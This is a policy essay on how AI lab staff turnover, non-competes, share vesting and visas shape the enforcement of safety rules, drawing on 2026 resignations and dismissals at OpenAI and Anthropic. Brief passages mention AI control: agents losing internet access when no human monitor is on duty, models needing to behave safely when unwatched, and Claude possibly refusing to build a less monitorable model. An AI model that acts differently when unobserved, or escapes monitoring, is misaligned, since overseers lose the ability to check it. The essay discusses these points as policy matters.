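### The executive dismissed in January 2026

The senior safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). In her case the company gave a specific reason, alleging sexual discrimination, which she denies.

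A specific accusation is easier to test. OpenAI has a strong case if the male employee complained before she objected to adult mode and witnesses support him, but she has a strong case if managers went looking for complaints only after she objected. Outsiders can't check the timing in the same way for the three researchers, because they don't know which event to date.

But she has fewer legal protections than they do. SB 53 would probably not cover her warnings, because harm to many users in separate incidents doesn't count as a single catastrophe. She could use California's general whistleblower law if she reported something she reasonably believed broke the law, such as the law on child-abuse material. As an executive, she almost certainly falls outside section 7, and a union contract wouldn't cover her either.

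### What staff say about speaking up

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang worries they will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), she described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI replied that safety debates happen there every day and are often "highly critical".

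These statements come from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may be afraid, but they may also trust the company's account or not want to discuss their colleagues' private affairs.

OpenAI could produce better evidence from the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. A drop from, say, 40 reports in the third quarter of 2026 to 15 in the fourth would be a warning sign, though the pause in OpenAI's work on its most capable models could also have reduced the number. OpenAI could also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had held back a concern since October. Any fall in candour would matter outside the company because, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the AI laboratories alone decide for now what the public learns about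 their safety incidents.

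## How movement between employers affects enforcement

Staff who fear reprisals for speaking up at one frontier developer can often get a job at another. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers or employees can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Managers listen more closely when they fear that people will leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman had seen this at Nigeria's state railway, which served its customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and public money covered the lost income.

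Labour economists have tested whether employees quit less when they have a say at work. Richard Freeman, in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980), found that American union members quit less often than similar workers on similar pay. He concluded that grievance procedures and bargaining had replaced some resignations, though union members may also differ from other workers in ways he couldn't measure. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) used a cleaner test, because a Finnish law of 1991 gave workers a right to representatives on company boards only at firms with at least 150 employees. The law had no effect on how many people quit, perhaps because a few board seats give workers too little influence to affect their decisions about leaving.

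### What a threat to leave can win

Events at OpenAI show how much power staff can gain from being able to change employers. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days, although the staff had no union and relied on no statute. But they had defeated the one body that could overrule the chief executive on safety, so researchers who are hard to replace don't always use their power to make a company more cautious.

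Frontier AI developers still fear losing staff. Wiblin argues that staff objections and public resignations work partly because companies worry that employees will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Steinhorn reports that attrition is a major concern for DeepMind's personnel department and that the company hasn't laid anyone off in years. New recruits are hard to train because the models can change before a recruit learns to work on them.

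Pay offers give some idea of how scarce top researchers are. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, a Meta executive, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. That summer, The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta. In August OpenAI paid special bonuses to many of its technical staff. Dario Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's individual offers because that would be unfair to colleagues at the same level.

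Nearly all of these concessions were money, as when Google raised pay at DeepMind in 2017 to keep its founders from breaking away. Suppose ten researchers threaten to quit unless the company spends two more weeks testing a model. If a $2 million bonus would keep each of them, the company can retain all ten for $20 million, and it will offer the bonuses if the delay would cost it $100 million in sales. The researchers can win the two weeks only by refusing the money together, because the company can pay them one at a time.

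### What a company loses when its critics leave

A researcher who resigns usually gives up any claim over the loss of her job. American courts treat a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left. In Britain, the employer must have seriously breached the contract. An evaluator might meet either standard if her managers took away her work after she reported a failed test, but not if she left because a model frightened her. A researcher who has left can still give evidence to a regulator, but her knowledge soon goes out of date. She can no longer use SB 53's internal reporting channel or vote in a union ballot.

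Mobility also makes retaliation cheaper, because a company may owe a dismissed researcher little if a rival soon hires her. Her new job protects her income, but a small award does less than a large one to deter the company from retaliating against her former colleagues.

Turnover is hard to measure from outside. The venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta's figure is equivalent to turnover of 20% a year, and DeepMind's to about 12%. These estimates predate the hiring and resignations of 2026.

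The effect on a union drive is easy to calculate. As an illustration, take a campaign that begins with 500 supporters in an office of 1,000 and lasts seven months, about as long as the DeepMind campaign had lasted by December. If 20% of staff leave each year, the number of original supporters still there is

500 × 0.8^(7/12) ≈ 439.

At 12% turnover, about 465 supporters would remain. If the office replaces everyone who leaves, at the higher turnover rate 122 newcomers arrive during the campaign, and the union needs the support of half of them to stay at 500. This assumes that supporters and opponents leave at the same rate. If supporters leave faster, say at 30% a year because they are the unhappiest, about 406 remain.

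Sofia Liguori's resignation shows both of Hirschman's effects. The union drive at DeepMind, in which she had taken part, lost a committed supporter when she left. But she also put public pressure on Google over its lifetime ban on criticism, and Steinhorn reports that current employees think the bad publicity may have made management more cautious in dealing with the organisers.

### David Robinson and the loss of experience

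David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in late September 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wants scientists to learn how to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching before anyone builds a much more capable one. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

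Robinson called himself "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI after only three and a half years there (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The company's growth is enough to explain this without high turnover. OpenAI had about 400 employees when he joined and 4,500 by March 2026, so he would have been in the longest-serving tenth even if nobody had left. Still, someone who has written 12 safety reports can notice when the next one leaves out a test that the others included, and his successor may not.

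Some senior staff leave for reasons other than protest. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026. By job title, only Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, worked mainly on safety or ethics. The others included the chief operating officer and the heads of revenue and marketing. Even when safety staff leave, their reasons can be unclear. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he resigned in February but didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

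### Jacob Coxon and the effect of a public exit

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years there and at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure of the race, though not fake, and thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. According to KJZZ, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision to resign.

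Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to later. So he had no breach to report, and a whistleblower law would have helped him little. His post was viewed over 115 million times within about a day. Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point that led others in the industry to say what they already believed. Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed many of the same people.

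Coxon's experience is also a poor guide to what the next resignation will achieve. Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier laboratories since 2023, and the others attracted much less attention. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026), but left them to decide which ones.

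Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Anthropic employees can evidently say such things without losing their jobs, at least if they are as senior as Hubinger.

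### The debate over quitting

Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that staff who fear catastrophe should quit, whatever their role and however good their employer. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Alexander's objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development, but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without a pause, survival may depend on whether the leading companies employ people who take the danger seriously, and mass resignations would remove them.

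Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that a researcher who refuses a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind won't slow the company down, because someone equally good but less concerned about the risk will take it. He recommends that people publicly state their red lines before accepting such jobs and coordinate with colleagues if they have to resign. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar choice in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

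Mowshowitz thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He accepts that a pause may fail and that someone should prepare for that. But he argues that resignations with a public warning have clearly worked, and that moderate versions of SURA probably help even without a pause. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind staying. He argues that "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" leads to the same race whether a nationalist or a careful philosopher says it.

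The arguments for staying partly conflict. Halberstadt assumes that companies can easily replace a researcher, whereas Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, bases his case for organising on the claim that they can't. Both may be right about different people. A company would struggle to replace a dozen of its best researchers in the same week, but could probably fill one ordinary evaluator's post within a month or two. Top researchers can therefore win more by threatening to leave. The company would lose little if the evaluator left, so she probably has more influence as a witness, a claimant or a union member, provided she is willing to use it. If she stays but never objects, the company still benefits from her work and her reputation for caution.

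Halberstadt's public red lines are a good way to combine exit with voice. Twenty evaluators could announce that they will resign if the company releases a model without finishing its listed tests. The company would know before making its decision that it stood to lose them. The threat is credible only if the line is clear enough that everyone can tell when the company has crossed it, and if the evaluators can afford to leave.

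Staff who plan to leave can first threaten to quit unless the company agrees to a demand, an option that Astral Codex Ten mentions. The blog also recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice. It warns that staff who complain internally and then leak information anonymously are easy to identify, and that some companies check how often each person opened a leaked document.

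### Non-competes and garden leave

Whether a threat to leave is credible depends partly on the law. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 it has also forbidden employers to try to enforce them, and has treated them as void even if the employee signed in another state. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and join Anthropic immediately, as long as she takes no trade secrets. In 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before he joined OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor.

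The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still determines whether a non-compete is enforceable.

Two natural experiments suggest that non-compete clauses reduce movement between employers. Michigan accidentally legalised non-competes in 1985, and *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in comparable states. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) linked the ban to an 11% rise in mobility and 4% higher pay for new hires.

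English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and is no wider or longer than reasonably necessary. Employers can also put employees on garden leave, during which they are paid but may not work for anyone. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some researchers working on its Gemini models to six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers to a year. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, urged people not to sign such contracts and said that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair.

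AI changes so quickly that a researcher who spends a year on garden leave comes back to models she has never tested. She is still an employee during the leave, so she remains bound by her duties to the company. A non-compete, by contrast, may leave her free to join a university or the AI Security Institute, depending on its wording.

Under the English case *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), an employee is no longer bound by her non-compete if her employer wrongfully dismisses her or breaks the contract so seriously that she is entitled to resign. If DeepMind had promised a head of evaluations ten working days with every final model and repeatedly gave her two, she could resign and argue that she was free to join a rival at once, despite a year-long non-compete. That risk might make the company more careful to give her the full ten days.

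The British government proposed in 2023 to cap non-competes at three months, but never made the proposal law. The cap would not have restricted garden leave, so employers could still have kept people out of the market by paying them through longer notice periods. In November 2025 the government published new options, which included a cap and a complete ban, but it doesn't seem to have changed the law by December 2026.

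Hirschman's theory predicts that workers will speak up more where it is harder to leave. The only campaign for formal union recognition at a frontier developer fits this, since it is in London, where leaving takes longest. But this is a single case, and British recognition law and Google's military contracts probably matter more than the difficulty of leaving.

### Shares

Unvested shares keep many researchers from leaving, even without any legal restriction. Shares usually vest over four years, so a researcher who leaves one year into a $2 million grant gives up $1.5 million, plus any later rise in the value of those shares. According to Axios, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares there would have vested after six. He kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI.

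Competition has shortened some of the waits before shares begin to vest. OpenAI ended its six-month wait for new recruits in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. A rival can compensate a researcher for the unvested shares she leaves behind, but a charity or government institute almost never can. Vesting therefore does little to deter a researcher from moving to another frontier developer, but far more to deter her from leaving the industry and criticising it.

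Vested shares can also discourage people from leaving, because employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell. OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. A company that decides who may take part in such a sale can punish a critic without cancelling their shares, so the threat of cancellation in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements was only one of its means of pressure. A stock-market listing like the one Anthropic has planned weakens that control once staff are free to sell. It could also give more people enough money to resign on principle.

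Some share plans cancel awards if the holder joins a competitor. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a term in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), but the California Supreme Court refused to enforce one in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965). Many share plans specify Delaware law, so a researcher in San Francisco should check which state's law her plan specifies before she resigns. However, California law limits an employer's power to impose another state's rules on her.

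### Visas and travel limits

Immigration rules make it harder for many researchers to change jobs. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. An H-1B worker may start with a new employer as soon as that employer files a petition for her. But she may have to restart part of her application for permanent residence, which can take many years for people born in India or China. In Britain, a researcher on a Skilled Worker visa needs a new sponsor and a new approval to change employers.

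Workers on employer-sponsored visas find it harder to quit or speak up, because they might have to leave the country if they are dismissed. Visas that aren't tied to an employer would help with both problems. Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a sponsoring employer, and outstanding researchers can apply for American permanent residence on their own behalf.

In China, the limits apply to leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. The Information reported that the developer DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company held their passports. Researchers in this position can still move between Chinese companies, but they can't pressure an employer by threatening to go abroad. They also have fewer chances to discuss safety problems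 with foreign colleagues.

### Why terms won at one developer may not spread

A promise in a contract or collective agreement binds the employer that made it. A researcher with a right to refuse military work loses that right if she moves to a rival. Many people make such moves. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* mentions Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, who joined Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk and went from Anthropic to OpenAI.

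Work can also move between employers. When Google gave up the Pentagon's Project Maven after staff protests, the data company Palantir took it over, as Lovely notes. A company with offices in several countries can move work between them. If a London agreement limited how many releases an evaluator could cover, Google could send the extra releases to a team in California.

Some terms spread because employers compete for the same people. OpenAI followed Anthropic on access for evaluators, and Liguori could embarrass DeepMind by comparing its contract with those of other laboratories. A term spreads most easily if it attracts recruits and costs the employer little, as removing a gagging clause does. Rivals have a reason not to copy a rule that delays releases by two weeks.

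Employers can't respond to staff departures by agreeing not to hire from one another. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of promising not to approach each other's staff. The companies settled and agreed to stop. About 64,000 workers brought a class action over these and related agreements. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million in 2015, or roughly $6,500 per worker before legal costs. Lucasfilm, Pixar and Intuit had already paid a total of $20 million.

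If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to hire each other's evaluators for six months before a release, they would very probably break antitrust law, even if their aim was to keep testing teams together. Each company could instead pay its own evaluators to stay until the tests are finished. A narrow no-hire agreement is more likely to be lawful if it supports a genuine joint project, as when METR and a developer agree not to recruit each other's staff during an inspection. Agreements between staff of rival laboratories raise separate antitrust problems.

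### Rules for the whole sector

A public rule that covers every developer removes the advantage of offering worse terms. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for bodies that negotiate pay and conditions across adult social care and for school support staff. The Act creates no such body for AI, but Parliament could set one up to cap working hours or the number of releases per evaluator. It would cover only staff in Britain, so developers could still move the work abroad. Conditions on selling a model reach further. For example, a developer in California must meet the EU AI Act's duties to offer its model in the EU, wherever its evaluators live.

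#### Licences for people

In other professions, some duties follow a person from job to job. A licensed engineer in the United States must put public safety first and may seal only work that she is competent to approve. A British doctor must raise concerns about patients' safety and can lose her registration if she ignores a serious danger. If AI evaluators were licensed too, they could tell any employer, including a rival that hired them, that they would lose their licence if they signed an unfinished test report.

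A licence helps an evaluator only if the company needs her signature. Most American states don't require a licence for engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, and if lawmakers copied that exemption, it would cover nearly everyone at an AI developer. Lawmakers would also have to decide what an evaluator must know to qualify, in a field that changes every few months.

A professional duty doesn't necessarily protect someone's job either. In 1972 the San Francisco area's new railway, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. Later that year a train overran the end of the line at Fremont. The engineers' professional institute argued in court that every engineer's contract should include an implied duty to protect the public, but the three settled for a reported $75,000 before the court ruled.

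In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court went a little further, holding that a professional code can sometimes make a dismissal unlawful. The case was brought by a doctor who had refused to continue research on a children's medicine that contained a high dose of saccharin, and later resigned. The court rejected her claim because the Hippocratic oath contained no clear rule against the research. A code for evaluators would therefore need specific duties, such as "do not approve a release if a required test is incomplete". It would also need a disciplinary body that companies don't control, because companies could otherwise use complaints to end a critic's career.

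#### Protection that moves with the worker

Retaliation can also come from the next employer. A laboratory may avoid hiring someone who reported her previous employer, and she would find this hard to prove. In Britain, 2018 regulations bar public health-service employers from rejecting an applicant because she appears to have made a protected disclosure. The same rule for frontier developers would be fairly easy to write. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers job applicants, but mainly for information they learned while applying.

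Employees cannot easily keep unvested shares when they change employers. An employment contract could let shares continue to vest for a year if an employee resigns after the company ignores a documented report of a failed test. Companies would object that people could leave with a year's worth of shares whenever a test went badly, so an outside decision-maker would have to confirm that the report was reasonable.

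#### Rules for the activity

Turnover affects enforcement least when a rule applies to the activity. The monitoring-desk rule, which cuts off AI agents' internet access when nobody is on duty, works the same way however long the team has worked there. American nuclear regulation combines a staffing minimum with personal licences. An operator's licence covers a particular plant and expires when she stops working for its owner. If too many operators leave, the owner has to shut the reactor down or train replacements, so it has a strong reason to keep the operators it has.

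Requiring a minimum number of qualified evaluators for each model release would give ordinary evaluators bargaining power they now lack. If a release required four evaluators who had qualified on the developer's own systems, and qualification took three months, even one resignation could delay a launch. The company would have to treat its evaluators well or keep spare ones. But the rule needs an inspector to check compliance, because the evaluators who must sign off may be the people least willing to stop a release that will make their shares more valuable.

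### Will automation end this bargaining power?

Supporters of organising often warn, as Alexander does on Astral Codex Ten, that researchers should organise before automation makes them obsolete. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable. Lovely thinks the power of AI workers is near its peak. All of them want researchers to organise, so they have a reason to stress the urgency, but Anthropic's own figures give their warning some support.

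Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in early 2028, but this forecast is weak because the figures come from one company, which used its own models to rate the work, and because the easiest tasks to hand over may have gone first. Claude leads under human supervision, so 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

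Demand for researchers also depends on the total amount of work. If people still lead 74% of it, a company needs as many researchers as before once the total has grown by about 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026 while Claude took on more of the work. Until AI can do nearly everything, the remaining human tasks may even become more valuable, because more of the AI's output depends on each one.

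Strikes could become ineffective earlier than that. Today a research team that walks out stops its project. If AI agents supervised by a few managers could keep the project going for three months, the company could wait until the strikers needed their salaries. Refusals would become less effective for the same reason. If an engineer declined to build a model that was harder to monitor, her manager could ask Claude, which might also refuse but has no contract, no vote in a ballot and no right to complain to the Labor Board.

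Automation would also leave fewer people to see what is happening. If 12 people supervise a training run instead of 200 working on it, fewer people can notice and report a skipped test, and the company can more easily guess who reported it. The people who supervise the agents and can stop them would become more important to the public, while most of their colleagues would lose influence.

While researchers are still scarce, they can win terms that will remain in force when they no longer are. Unlike a pay rise, a legally binding staffing minimum won in 2026 might stop a dangerous release in 2029, if the company can't cancel it once it needs fewer people.
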